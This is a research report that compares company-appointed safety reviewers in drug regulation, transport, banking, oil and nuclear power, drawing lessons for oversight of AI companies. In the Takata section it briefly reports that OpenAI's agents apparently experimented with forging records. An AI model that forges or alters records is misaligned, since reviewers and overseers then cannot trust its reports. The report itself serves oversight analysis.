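Two earlier studies had found no significant link between financial ties and votes. Pham-Kanter attributed the new result to a much larger data set. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) reports that owning part of the sponsor or giving paid talks for it alone was also associated with more favourable votes. Members who took honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to support the sponsor than members with no ties.

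Despite the contrast in the table, the 2014 figures alone can't show that members tied only to the sponsor really differed from members with mixed ties. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the plausible range for members with mixed ties at about 0.8 to 1.7, which includes the 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor.

Newer work, which Kanter presented in January 2026 at the American Economic Association session *Expertise, Regulatory Incentives, and Oversight in Health Care* (2026), makes the contrast more believable. It covers 21 years and compares how the same committee member votes on drugs from companies that pay them and on drugs from other companies. Ties to the sponsor made a favourable vote 15 percentage points more likely, while ties to competitors made no difference. A larger share of sponsor-tied members also made a favourable majority more likely, so the bias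 could affect a committee's verdict as well as individual votes.

The bias appeared mainly on questions other than approval, such as what to do about safety problems in a drug already on sale. Kanter's summary includes no explanation for this. Perhaps members take more care over approval votes because journalists and investors watch them. If so, an AI company's reviewers might judge a well-publicised release impartially but favour the company on less visible questions, such as whether a flaw discovered later is serious enough to withdraw a model.

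Other research has found weaker effects. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, by Lurie and colleagues, examined 221 meetings and found only a weak relationship between members' conflicts of interest and their votes. Excluding the members with conflicts would not have changed the outcomes. A 2005 meeting on a group of painkillers that included Vioxx was an exception. Members with conflicts cast 93% of their votes in the drugs' favour, compared with 56% for the others, and without their votes the result would have changed for two of the three drugs.

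*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review of 18 studies, calls the evidence on whether members' financial ties are related to their votes mixed. The evidence is much more consistent for members of the public who speak at the meetings but don't vote. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony.

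### Depending on one company

Money is the obvious explanation for the difference between exclusive and mixed ties. A member paid only by the sponsor could lose that income by voting against its drug. A member who also works for competitors has other clients, and may even please some of them by opposing the drug. Such members also tend to be in demand, so they can risk annoying a company.

However, the sponsor also chooses whom to pay. It has good reason to appoint doctors who already believe in its drug to its advisory board, and doctors who helped plan the trials will naturally find those trials convincing. The 2026 design compares each member's votes across sponsors, so it accounts for members who are friendly to all drug companies. It accounts less well for a member who joined a particular company because they admired its drug. For an outsider deciding how much to trust a favourable vote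 from such a person, it hardly matters whether payment or prior belief explains it, since the vote is weaker evidence in either case.

Someone who reviews safety for a single AI company is in a similar position to a member of a drug sponsor's advisory board. The company or its charity selects the reviewer, who has no competing client. FDA committees mix people who have ties to the sponsor with people who have none, whereas everyone on an AI company's own committee may owe their seat to the company. The comparison has limits, because FDA advisers are mostly working scientists, not former officials. A retired general with a pension and other offers may depend less on an AI company than a doctor does on a drug company that funds their research.

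The results support using reviewers who work for several AI developers, but ties to several companies may protect against bias less well in AI than in medicine. When the FDA approves one company's heart drug, a rival loses sales. AI developers may all gain from a lenient reviewer, because if the reviewer accepts a weak safety test from one developer, the others can ask for the same treatment.

Advisers can also have indirect ties to industry. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, checked whether drug companies funded the advocacy groups in which patient and consumer representatives on FDA committees were active. The FDA has given less attention to these ties than to those of its scientists. A former official at a think tank funded by an AI company would have a similar conflict without receiving any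 money personally.

Even an unbiased committee has influence only when the regulator consults it. The FDA's decisions agreed with its advisers' votes 86% of the time, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*, but the share of drugs it sent to a committee fell from about half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. A researcher told the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) that by late 2025 the agency had cancelled nearly all such meetings and was convening ad hoc panels whose members had apparent intellectual conflicts of interest. AI companies are also free to stop consulting their advisers or to choose different ones.

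### The argument from scarce expertise

Defenders of these ties say the people who know most about a drug have usually worked with its makers. McComas (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, calls this the "shared pool" dilemma, because government and industry recruit from the same group of scientists. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* gives the example of a rare-disease specialist who helped run a drug's trial. If she is one of the world's few experts on the disease, barring her may leave a committee that doesn't understand it.

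There is good evidence that advisers with industry ties know more than those without. Kyle and Camara found in *Experts and Financial Ties* that advisers with ties publish more and win more federal research grants. Their statistical model, which estimates skill and bias separately, linked ties to both greater skill and greater bias. Removing the ties would have changed votes only slightly.

*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) reports that a law passed by Congress that effectively barred members with conflicts of interest led to a sharp drop in the committees' average expertise. Votes for approval went up, though one would expect them to fall if conflicted members had been pushing bad drugs through. Less expert members may find it harder to spot a flaw in a trial, or may be more reluctant to challenge the company's scientists.

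This argument is strong against excluding everyone with a tie, but weaker against excluding only people tied to the company under review. At the median meeting in Pham-Kanter's 2014 data, only about 13% of those present had reported a conflict. In Lurie and colleagues' data, only 22% of committee members' conflicts involved the sponsor, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The FDA could have barred the members with those conflicts and kept most of its experts, including those who worked for competitors and showed no detectable bias, which is roughly what Kanter recommends. That policy would still not help when a rare disease has only three specialists and all of them worked on the same trial.

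It is harder to test whether a ban on industry jobs would deter people from joining the FDA. None of these researchers observed a real ban, so any estimate of the size of the effect is a guess. Drug companies can pay FDA staff twice as much as the agency does, according to a former head of its drug centre cited by Yang, so some recruits presumably accept the lower salary because they plan to move later. In Yang's study, leavers and stayers did not differ significantly in seniority, length of service or degrees, so industry was not taking the best people, at least on those crude measures.

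An agency can lose staff much faster to political upheaval than to industry hiring. Gingery (2026), in *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*, reported that the FDA lost a fifth of its review staff in one year, about the same share of Yang's sample that went to work for drug applicants over more than a decade.

A shortage of independent experts is a more serious problem in AI, because many of the people who can test advanced models well have worked for one of the few companies that build them. A rule against any past tie would exclude Paul Christiano from OpenAI's committee. Using experts who work for competitors suits the FDA, but this compromise is also harder for AI companies to copy. A government agency invites those experts to vote, whereas an AI company would have to let a rival's adviser read its unreleased test results.

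## Transport companies that hired former safety officials

Several transport companies have put a former government official in charge of a one-off safety review after a deadly accident or near miss, which no AI company is known to have done. Government investigators often examine the same events, so outsiders can compare their findings with those of the company's reviewer. Carmakers and airlines also hire ex-regulators to deal with the agencies they used to work for.

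We found no good statistical study of whether car, aviation or rail companies have fewer recalls, penalties or failed inspections after hiring former safety officials. Emery and Faccio's main results concern government contracts. The evidence on transport safety comes mostly from official inquiries and case histories. These usually follow a disaster, so they are more useful for explaining how a hire went wrong than for estimating how often that happens.

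### A government check on former road safety staff

The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2011) came closest to a statistical test. Two senators had asked whether former staff of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, could unduly influence its investigations of defective cars. The inspector general counted 40 people who left NHTSA for the car industry or related work between 1984 and 2010. Four had run the agency, and only four came from the office that investigates defects.

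The inspector general's staff then read the files of 46 investigations into Toyota, Honda, Nissan and Volkswagen, which together employed six of the former officials or used their law firms. In 24 cases the carmaker recalled vehicles or took some other action. NHTSA closed seven cases after an initial review and 14 after a further one. It could not find the papers for the last case, a rejected petition about sudden acceleration in 1984 Hondas. The outcomes did not differ significantly from those in other cases, and none of the 18 current NHTSA staff interviewed could recall undue pressure.

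This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the former staff had written to NHTSA or met its officials in only six of the 46 cases. The samples were also small. If the comparison group was the 60 cases that the inspector general sampled elsewhere in the review, a rough calculation suggests that the review would probably have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points in the share of cases that ended in action. The review also counted both recalls and technical bulletins as "action", so it could not have detected a favour that made a recall smaller.

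Consumer Watchdog (2018), an American advocacy group, overstated the inspector general's figures when it wrote that 23 car industry executives had moved into top jobs at NHTSA. The inspector general's list shows that most of the 23 were engineers and only one became a director.

### Former regulators in Toyota's Washington office

Toyota is the best-documented example of a company whose former regulators dealt with their old agency. According to ProPublica, Christopher Tinto joined Toyota from NHTSA in 1994 and Christopher Santucci followed in 2003. ProPublica, citing Bloomberg News, also reported that the two men helped end at least four NHTSA investigations into unintended acceleration.

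NHTSA opened eight such investigations between 2003 and April 2009, and by then only two had led to recalls. One was Toyota's 2007 recall of 55,000 floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal. In a later internal presentation, Toyota's Washington office, where both men worked, said it had saved the company over $100 million by negotiating a limited recall, and millions more by delaying new safety rules.

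In August 2009 a Lexus with an unsecured mat of the wrong type crashed in California, killing a highway patrol officer, Mark Saylor, and members of his family. In early November Toyota announced a recall of about 3.8 million vehicles over trapped pedals. No one can know whether a wider recall in 2007 would have prevented the crash, because Saylor's car was a later model. But the Transportation Secretary later told Congress that replacing the worst mats and warning drivers would never have dealt with the risk adequately.

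New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported that Senator Barbara Boxer blamed pressure on NHTSA from people with "too close a relationship". The inspector general found no evidence of that. NHTSA may also have been right to drop some of the cases, since NASA engineers later helped it search for an electronic cause and found none. The narrow mat recall is harder to defend, but the inspector general's figures would have included it among the cases that ended in action.

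In 2008, two Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspectors told Congress that their supervisors had let Southwest Airlines break safety rules for years. They also testified that the airline had deliberately hired former FAA inspectors, according to *Whistleblowers* by Judicial Watch, a conservative advocacy group. In 2009, Southwest agreed to pay a $7.5 million fine, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Inspector Cozy With American Airlines Exec Ignored Safety Tips* (2018). An inspector general recommended that the FAA rotate its inspectors and revise its revolving-door policy, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Broken Government*.

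These former officials were all hired to represent their companies, not to review anything, and at Toyota they seem to have done it well. The risk for outsiders is that a company can give one person both jobs. FreightWaves' *C-suite revolving door* lists several transport officials who went straight to companies working on self-driving vehicles. One of them, former NHTSA head Nicole Nason, became both chief safety officer and head of external affairs at Cavnue.

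### Four reviews by former officials

The table covers companies that asked a former official to examine their safety or quality. Hart had chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

| Company | Former official | Appointed | Subject | Public report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Rodney Slater, Transportation Secretary under Clinton | March 2010, during the acceleration recalls | Quality and safety procedures in North America | May 2011 |
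| Takata | Samuel Skinner, an earlier Transportation Secretary | December 2014, during the airbag recalls | Current quality practices | February 2016 |
| Uber | Christopher Hart, former NTSB chair | May 2018, after a test car killed a pedestrian | Safety culture of its self-driving unit | None found |
| Boeing | Kirkland Donald, retired admiral | January 2024, after a panel blew off an airliner | Quality control at its factories and suppliers | None found |

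### Toyota's panel criticises its host

Slater helped pick the other six members of Toyota's panel, according to Toyota's *Leading Safety and Quality Experts Named* (2010), and the company's North American managers approved them. Five of the seven had held senior government posts, but only Slater and a former vice-chair of the NTSB had held theirs in transport. Another member, Brian O'Neill, had led the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a private crash-testing group, for more than 20 years.

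The Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel printed its charter in its report, *A Road Forward* (2011), so its terms of reference are unusually clear. Members received a fee, signed a confidentiality agreement and served for two years, after which Toyota's managers could extend their appointments. The panel's chief operating officer had been Slater's chief of staff in government. Its lawyers came from Patton Boggs, where Slater was a partner, so his firm presumably earned money from the review as well.

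The panel had good access. Members toured factories and test tracks in the United States and Japan, questioned engineers, and met Toyota's president, Akio Toyoda. They also heard from some of the company's fiercest critics, including the Center for Auto Safety. They asked for and were shown documents and sworn testimony from lawsuits against Toyota, and they analyzed drivers' complaints to NHTSA themselves.

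The panel's scope was much narrower. It did not try to assign fault, investigate any particular crash or recall, or judge whether Toyota had obeyed the law. Its charter allowed it to commission its own study of the electronic throttle, which many drivers suspected was defective, but the panel described no such study. It relied on tests by NASA and NHTSA and on work by Exponent, an engineering firm Toyota had hired. The panel praised Exponent's thoroughness before the firm's reports were public.

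Even so, the report criticised the Washington office's $100 million boast and told Toyota to stop treating delayed rules and smaller recalls as "wins". The panel called it ironic that NHTSA had surveyed almost 2,000 Lexus owners to find out how pedals got stuck, since going to see a problem at its source was supposed to be Toyota's own principle. When the panel asked who was in charge of safety, Toyota named an executive whose official biography did not mention safety.

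The panel also found that Toyota had been slow to share warnings across borders. The company had recalled a Lexus model in Britain in 2000 because a mat could interfere with the pedal, and the panel thought better communication would have helped American staff respond faster to similar complaints. Until shortly before the report, Toyota had only one device in the United States that could read its cars' crash recorders, while Ford and General Motors let anyone buy the devices that read theirs.

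Toyota appointed a chief safety technology officer for the whole company in April 2011, on the panel's recommendation. It had already given its American executives a say in recalls. It did not give the regions a seat on the board, which it had just cut from 27 members to 11, all of them executives at the Japanese parent. It is unclear how much the panel caused these changes, because Toyota was also under pressure from Congress, the courts and NHTSA. Toyota agreed to pay nearly $50 million in fines over allegations that it had reported defects late (Los Angeles Times, 2011).

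Insurance Journal (2011) pointed out that the report revealed nothing new about what led to the recalls. The panel had seen some of the lawsuit papers, but its job was to advise on better procedures. It had no duty to establish who had known what, so the report left out an important question. The panel wrote of "skepticism and defensiveness", but in 2014 Toyota admitted that it had misled customers about trapped and sticking pedals, and agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a US Justice Department criminal investigation.

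Toyota employed some former officials who helped it limit recalls and others who publicly told it to stop being proud of that. Both groups knew Washington well and were paid by Toyota. They differed mainly in what Toyota had asked them to do and whether they could publish.

### Takata's panel and the falsified tests

Takata made airbag inflators that could burst and throw debris at people in the car. By early 2016 the inflators had been linked to at least ten deaths, and manufacturers had recalled more than 40 million vehicles since 2008, according to Aerossurance's *Airbag Explosions*. Takata chose Skinner to lead a review, and a month later he named six more members in the Independent Takata Corporation Quality Assurance Panel's *Six Automotive, Transportation and Manufacturing Experts Appointed* (2015). At least two were former heads of NHTSA, according to Gardner Web's *Panel Blames Takata’s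 Corporate Culture for Airbag Crisis*, so this panel knew car safety regulation better than Toyota's had.

The Takata panel's job was to examine how the company responded to quality concerns, compare its current manufacturing with best practice, and recommend improvements (Independent Takata Corporation Quality Assurance Panel, 2016). The members spent about a year on this. Less is known about their pay and access than about those of Toyota's panel, although the Associated Press' *Takata panel finds problems with its air bag quality processes* confirms that Takata hired them.

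The panel found that Takata had no programme for discovering faults in airbags once they were in cars, and that it relied on carmakers and regulators to set its tests. Products moved on to the next stage of development even when they had not met the requirements of the previous one, according to motors.mega.mu's *Takata Review Panel Flags Quality Control Problems* (2016). The panel also proposed expiry dates for airbags across the US industry, which would have cost Takata's customers money. MRO Magazine's *Takata to Act on All Recommendations of Independent Quality Assurance Panel* reported that Takata promised to act on every recommendation.

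The Senate Commerce Committee was investigating a different question, whether Takata had manipulated test data. It had obtained internal Takata messages, including a 2005 memorandum in which an engineer raised serious concerns about such manipulation. Takata told the committee that it could not substantiate another allegation, about a different inflator. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the committee's 2016 report found that Takata had apparently manipulated data. A year later Takata agreed to plead guilty to a federal fraud charge over false test reports to carmakers.

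A panel that assumed the test records were accurate could have recommended better tests for years without discovering that the records were false. The panel's members may have had suspicions, but their instructions were to focus on current practice. It is also impossible to tell whether their advice would have worked, because Takata filed for bankruptcy in June 2017, 16 months after the report.

An AI review could have the same weakness. A committee that asks whether a company has a good testing procedure may miss that someone has altered the results. It may also miss that the models have experimented with forging records, as METR and Redwood found OpenAI's agents had done.

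### Uber and Boeing leave little to judge

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped its road tests and in May hired Christopher Hart, who had chaired the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) until the year before, to advise on safety culture. Hart was an expert on how organisations drift into accidents, but his former NTSB colleagues were investigating the crash. No evidence suggests that his role at Uber softened their investigation.

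The NTSB reported in November 2019 that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and an inadequate safety culture. The software had not been designed to allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had by then changed its procedures, but no report by Hart could be found, nor any details of his pay or access, so outsiders cannot tell which changes were his. Uber kept recruiting from government, and in December 2018 Consumer Watchdog criticised it for hiring Nat Beuse, a senior NHTSA official. Uber agreed to sell the unit in 2020, and the later owner's safety record would be weak evidence about Hart's advice.

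On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, though nobody died. Within two weeks, Boeing appointed Donald to lead a team of outside experts and give his recommendations to the chief executive and a committee of the board. He had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which has a reputation for strict quality control, but he had never regulated aircraft makers.

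That chief executive left in August 2024. Nearly three years after Donald's appointment, no public version of his findings has turned up. He may have criticized Boeing harshly in private, and Boeing may have acted on the criticism, but that possibility is of no use to outsiders. The NTSB published its findings, which show that the plug left the factory without the four bolts meant to hold it, after workers removed it and made no record of the job. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and oversight, and also faulted the FAA. Donald could only make recommendations, whereas the FAA limited production of the 737 MAX soon after the accident and did not raise the limit until October 2025.

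In 2022, before the accident, Boeing hired 85 former government officials, more than any other big defence contractor, according to a report for Senator Elizabeth Warren described in AviationPros' *How the Revolving Door at FAA Spins Boeing's Way*. Most presumably worked on military sales, and an FAA spokesman said that political appointees moved to industry more often than career staff. Still, the number of hires makes it doubtful that general government experience protects a manufacturer from mistakes on the factory floor.

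### What a public accident investigator can do

The NTSB owes its record to its powers and procedures rather than to better people, since companies can hire those people when they leave. Unlike an invited reviewer, it has legal authority to enter an accident site, inspect and test equipment, and subpoena documents and witnesses. The company under investigation usually supplies engineers who know the equipment, but it does not write the conclusions or decide when to publish them. The NTSB also releases much of the evidence, so other experts can check its reasoning.

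The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is in some ways no stronger than Slater's panel at Toyota. It can't order a company or a regulator to change anything, and American law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits so that investigators can concentrate on prevention. The NTSB also avoids assigning legal blame, so that isn't what made the company panels weak. Unlike them, it must determine the probable cause of a particular accident, which forces it to ask what people did and knew. Toyota's panel did not examine particular accidents, and Takata's looked at current practice.

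An investigator's independence from the regulator also matters. The NTSB could fault the FAA over the door plug because the two agencies are separate. But when NHTSA investigated Toyota, it was partly judging the results of its own earlier decisions to close cases.

AI has no equivalent in the United States. The government's testing centre cannot seize records after an incident. Senators can demand documents, as they did from Takata, but a congressional committee has few people who could analyse a model. METR and Redwood could visit OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack only because the company invited them.

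Calls for something stronger grew in September 2026. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts wanted a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named the FAA and the NTSB as models, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026). He said of future accidents, "We're going to learn as much as we can and react from each one." A company can promise that without accepting subpoenas or giving up control of the published account, so his praise for the NTSB does not yet show that he supports giving an AI investigator the same powers.

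The main obstacle is political. Only Congress can create such a body, and The News International described the Trump administration as having little interest in regulating AI while it competes with China. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, responded to calls to slow development by telling companies to stop "pretending you need anyone else's permission".

A plane crash is hard to hide and leaves wreckage, while an AI incident may leave only logs on the developer's own computers. An investigator would need companies to report incidents promptly, preserve the logs and provide access to unreleased models. It would also have to compete for the same small group of experts that the companies and the testing centre are already trying to hire.

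## Company-paid reviews in banking, oil, nuclear power and medicine

Banks, an oil company, a nuclear operator and a drug maker have also paid former officials to review them. Much more is on record about some of these reviews than about the ones at Uber and Boeing, because regulators, courts or independent researchers looked into the same events. In one case a regulator obtained the reviewers' emails and drafts, so outsiders can see how a finding changed before publication.

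### Promontory and the foreclosure reviews

In the 1990s Eugene Ludwig ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks. He later founded Promontory Financial Group, a consulting firm whose managers and staff included many former senior regulators, according to the National Law Review's *Understanding the Promontory Agreement re* (2015). Banks hired it to find weaknesses before a regulator did, or because a regulator had ordered them to hire a consultant.

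Promontory's best-known job followed the 2010 scandal over improperly signed foreclosure papers. The OCC and the Federal Reserve ordered 16 mortgage companies to hire consultants to search the foreclosures of 2009 and 2010 for borrowers harmed by errors. Promontory worked for Bank of America, Wells Fargo and PNC. The banks chose and paid the consultants, as American Banker's *Foreclosure Reviews Exorbitant for Banks, Gold Mines for Consultants* reported. Promontory had already done consulting work for Bank of America. Regulators had to approve each choice, and the Federal Reserve said they ruled out consultants who would be assessing their own earlier work.

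The job grew far larger than planned. At the Senate Banking Committee's 2013 hearing *Outsourcing Accountability*, Senator Sherrod Brown said at least two of the firms had first expected to charge $5 million to $8 million. PwC, an accounting firm, told the hearing that three of its clients had paid it about $425 million. Promontory's three clients paid it $927 million.

In January 2013, regulators began stopping the reviews before the consultants had finished. Fifteen companies agreed instead to pay $3.9 billion to about 4.4 million borrowers, according to *Foreclosure Review* (2014), a report by the GAO, Congress's audit office. That averages less than $900 each. The consultants had looked at about 100,000 files, but Promontory's Konrad Alt told the senators that the firm had not completed its random sample, so nobody could say how often the banks had harmed people. Senator Elizabeth Warren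 said the OCC had cited an error rate of 6.5%, while *G.A.O. Report Sees Deeper Bank Flaws in Foreclosures* described a 24% rate at one bank whose review was little more than half done. The GAO still judged the total payment reasonable.

Promontory's ties to banks and regulators don't explain this failure. Other consultants didn't finish either, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued 29 joint pieces of guidance while the work was under way. But outsiders had little chance of checking the consultants' independence. Regulators published Promontory's contract with Bank of America but blacked out the entire conflicts policy, which was more than two and a half pages long. The OCC had told one consultant more than once to improve its work, but refused to name that consultant to senators. Promontory, PwC and Deloitte each denied being the consultant in question.

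The parties disagreed about whom the consultants served. Alt's *Written Statement* (2013) describes the regulator as "effectively our client", although the contract was with the bank. At the same hearing, a Federal Reserve lawyer said that consultants worked for the organisation that had hired them. Staff also moved between consultancies and regulators. In January 2013 Promontory hired Julie Williams, who had been the OCC's chief counsel, and days later the OCC gave her old post to a Promontory managing director, according to American Banker's *How Promontory Financial Became Banking's Shadow Regulator*.

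### The edits for Standard Chartered

New York's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Services, later investigated an older Promontory project. In 2010 Standard Chartered, a British bank, was admitting to American regulators that it had evaded US sanctions. That April its lawyers hired Promontory to search old payments for dealings with sanctioned countries and people. The firm earned $54.5 million from the project and $12.4 million from other work for the bank between 2007 and 2014, according to a legal analysis by Zagaris (2016). New York relied partly on Promontory's reports when it settled with the bank for $340 million in 2012.

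The department opened its investigation of Promontory in 2013, collected thousands of documents and questioned seven current and former employees under oath. In August 2015 it concluded that the firm had shown "a lack of independent judgment". Promontory had changed its reports many times to make them more favourable to the bank, sometimes because the bank or its lawyers asked and sometimes on its own initiative.

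Courthouse News' *NY Slams Consultant Over Chartered Scandal* gives examples. A draft report said that certain transactions should be called to the authorities' attention, but after the bank's lawyer commented, the report said only that they might interest the authorities. A Promontory analyst wanted a more "sterile" title for a table called "missed terms", and later testified that he meant a more factually accurate one. Another wrote that the most important thing was to finish "without jeopardizing our relationship" with the bank. Zagaris adds that a Promontory managing director had the heading "New Potential Violations" changed to "Highlights of Changes", and that the firm left out timelines that would have shown violations increasing.

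Promontory replied that New York had taken a handful of emails out of context. The firm had reviewed about 131,000 transactions worth more than $590 billion, and it said the investigation had found "no substantive errors" in that work. Its lawyer also accused the department of a conflict of interest because Benjamin Lawsky, who led the department, was leaving to start a consulting firm that might gain from Promontory's troubles.

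New York's main complaint was about how Promontory described what it had counted, while the defence is a good answer only to a charge of miscounting. Some of the edits are defensible, since a consultant isn't a court and may reasonably hesitate to call a payment a violation. Removing the timelines is harder to excuse because it left the regulator with less information. A regulator who sees a dull heading and no trend has less reason to investigate further.

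The two sides settled fifteen days after the report. Under their agreement, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial Group, LLC*, the firm paid $15 million, a little over a quarter of what it had earned on the project. For six months it would take no new work that required the department to release confidential information to it. It also agreed to record every change that a client or a client's lawyer suggested to a report meant for the department. Promontory conceded that some of its actions fell short of the department's "current" requirements, but the department had announced its model standards for consultants in 2013, after the project ended. The firm did not admit that it had lacked independence.

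Alt had told the Senate two years earlier that Promontory already tracked such changes. He said the firm showed clients its preliminary results mainly to check facts, told them it wanted only factual corrections, and often sent the same results to the regulator. But he was describing reviews in which a regulator had formally designated the firm as independent. Standard Chartered's lawyers had hired Promontory without such a designation, even though regulators would read and rely on its reports. The safeguards may have depended on the type of contract.

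He also made the reputation argument that credit rating agencies had used after the financial crisis, saying that a firm that told clients what they wanted to hear would lose credibility once regulators came in and disagreed. In the Standard Chartered case, a regulator did check Promontory's work, but it began about two years after the last reports and needed the firm's emails to see what had changed.

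Consultants who are not former regulators have made such changes too. In 2014 PwC agreed to pay New York $25 million over a report on the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi. Eleven months into a year-long review, PwC discovered that the bank had told staff to strip revealing details from payment messages. PwC warned in its draft that it would have used a more searching method if it had known about the instructions. At the bank's request, it removed the warning and wrote that the instructions would not have affected the data. PwC was an accounting firm not particularly known for employing ex-regulators, so the arrangement with the client probably mattered more than the reviewers' careers.

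### BP's refinery panel

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. That August, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but doesn't regulate companies, issued an urgent recommendation that BP set up and fund an independent panel. The panel would examine the safety culture of BP's American refineries and how well head office oversaw them, and BP would make its report available to workers and the public. BP agreed and chose James Baker, a former Secretary of State, to lead the panel.

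Baker was a lawyer and diplomat with no background in refining, so the panel's expertise came from its other ten members (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). They included Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies how complex systems fail, and Frank Bowman, who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme before Kirkland Donald, who later reviewed Boeing. Isadore Rosenthal had served on the Chemical Safety Board, and Glenn Erwin came from the steelworkers' union.

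The report, published in January 2007, was severe. BP had measured its safety by how often workers were injured, for instance in falls, and that rate was improving. According to CBS News, the panel said BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence of good process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. The panel found "material deficiencies" at all five American refineries. It also named the chief executive, John Browne, and said process safety would probably have been better if he had led on it as visibly as he had on the environment (MarketWatch, 2007).

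Several things made that criticism possible. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, had asked for the review, so BP could not quietly drop it. The Board was also investigating the explosion and would publish its own conclusions, so a mild report would soon have embarrassed the panel. In March 2007 the Board blamed failures at every level of the company. BP could also tolerate the panel's subject, because the panel judged management systems and left the cause of the explosion to the Board. The criticism of Browne did less damage than it seems, because BP had announced four days before the panel reported that he would leave that summer.

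In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, the Board's chairman called the panel's work "thorough, independent, and credible". The Board had proposed the panel and so wanted it to succeed, but it had no reason to protect BP, which it was also about to criticise.

The panel recommended that an independent monitor check on BP and report to its board for five years. It also wanted the board to report progress to the public, according to Processing Magazine's *BP Acts on Advice of Safety Review Panel*. BP appointed L. Duane Wilson, a member of the panel, as the monitor. He knew exactly what the panel had meant but could hardly judge its advice impartially.

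He was still in that job on April 20, 2010, when the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded while working on a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and the well leaked oil for nearly three months. Critics can fairly say that the panel had not made BP a safe company. Its last recommendation, three years earlier, had asked BP to use the lessons of Texas City to become an industry leader in process safety, and BP's offshore business clearly had not become one.

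But the disaster is weak evidence of whether the panel improved the refineries, the only sites it had examined. A different division with different managers handled drilling, and another company, Transocean, owned and operated the rig. Better, though still imperfect, evidence came in October 2009, when the US workplace safety regulator proposed $87 million in fines over hazards it said BP had left uncorrected at Texas City. BP disputed much of this. Measuring the panel's effect properly would require comparing leaks and fires at the five refineries with those at similar plants over several years.

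The safest lesson to draw from Deepwater Horizon is that a company can accept a harsh review of one part of its business while the next accident develops in another. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began outside OpenAI's release process.

### The committee at TEPCO

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, which melted down after the tsunami of March 2011. Eighteen months later, TEPCO's board created a committee to monitor the company's reforms. TEPCO's *Framework for the Nuclear Reform* (2012) describes the committee as an advisory body to the board. Its chair, Dale Klein, had led the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission but had never regulated TEPCO.

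TEPCO could be accused of using the reputations of its outside reviewers to gain public trust. It wanted to restart other reactors despite strong public opposition, and *TEPCO sets up 3rd-party panel to improve nuclear safety, win trust* reported that the company hoped outside oversight would win support for the restarts. The committee also included TEPCO's chairman.

Klein criticised TEPCO publicly from the start. In December 2012, Claims Journal (2012) reported that he had at first found it hard to get accurate information from the company, and that the committee was concerned that TEPCO had not apologised for the disaster. He added that the company was changing.

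The sharpest rebuke came in July 2013, after TEPCO admitted that radioactive groundwater was leaking beyond the plant, which it had long denied, and that it had delayed releasing the test results. At a meeting in Tokyo, Klein told the company, "These actions indicate that you don't know what you are doing". Barbara Judge, a fellow committee member and former head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, said she was "disappointed and distressed". An AFP story, *Nuke experts blast Fukushima operator over toxic leaks* (2013), reported both remarks. The committee then sent TEPCO's board a report urging faster reform (Dalton, 2013, *Committee Criticises Tepco On Safety Reforms And Communications*).

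TEPCO kept Klein but did not change its practices at once. In early 2015 it admitted and apologised for failing to publish radiation readings from drainage channels at Fukushima for about ten months. The readings began in April 2014, less than a year after the public rebuke for the same fault. Japan's nuclear regulator also complained. *Nuclear watchdog takes TEPCO to task for delay in leakage report* (2015) says that the company had told the regulator about the contamination but not that levels rose whenever it rained.

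The committee oversaw an independent review of this lapse. Klein criticised the company again, then told foreign correspondents in Tokyo that he was optimistic about the clean-up. TEPCO put that remark in the headline of its press release. By August 2015 the committee was satisfied that TEPCO had kept a promise to publish more radiation data. The improvement may have come from the committee, the regulator's anger or the bad publicity, and there is no way to separate their effects.

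A few years later the committee reviewed TEPCO's assessment of itself and found significant progress towards a stronger safety culture, according to World Nuclear News' *Advisory committee reports on Tepco's self-assessment*. After later security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the plant TEPCO most wanted to restart, the regulator banned the company in 2021 from moving nuclear fuel there (World Nuclear News, *Regulator bans fuel loading at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa*). The failures suggest that the committee's earlier praise deserved less weight than the criticism, though they don't prove the praise was wrong, because guarding a plant against intruders is a different job from preventing a meltdown. TEPCO responded by creating another independent committee to check the company's own account of the causes and look for signs of decay in its culture (TEPCO (2021)).

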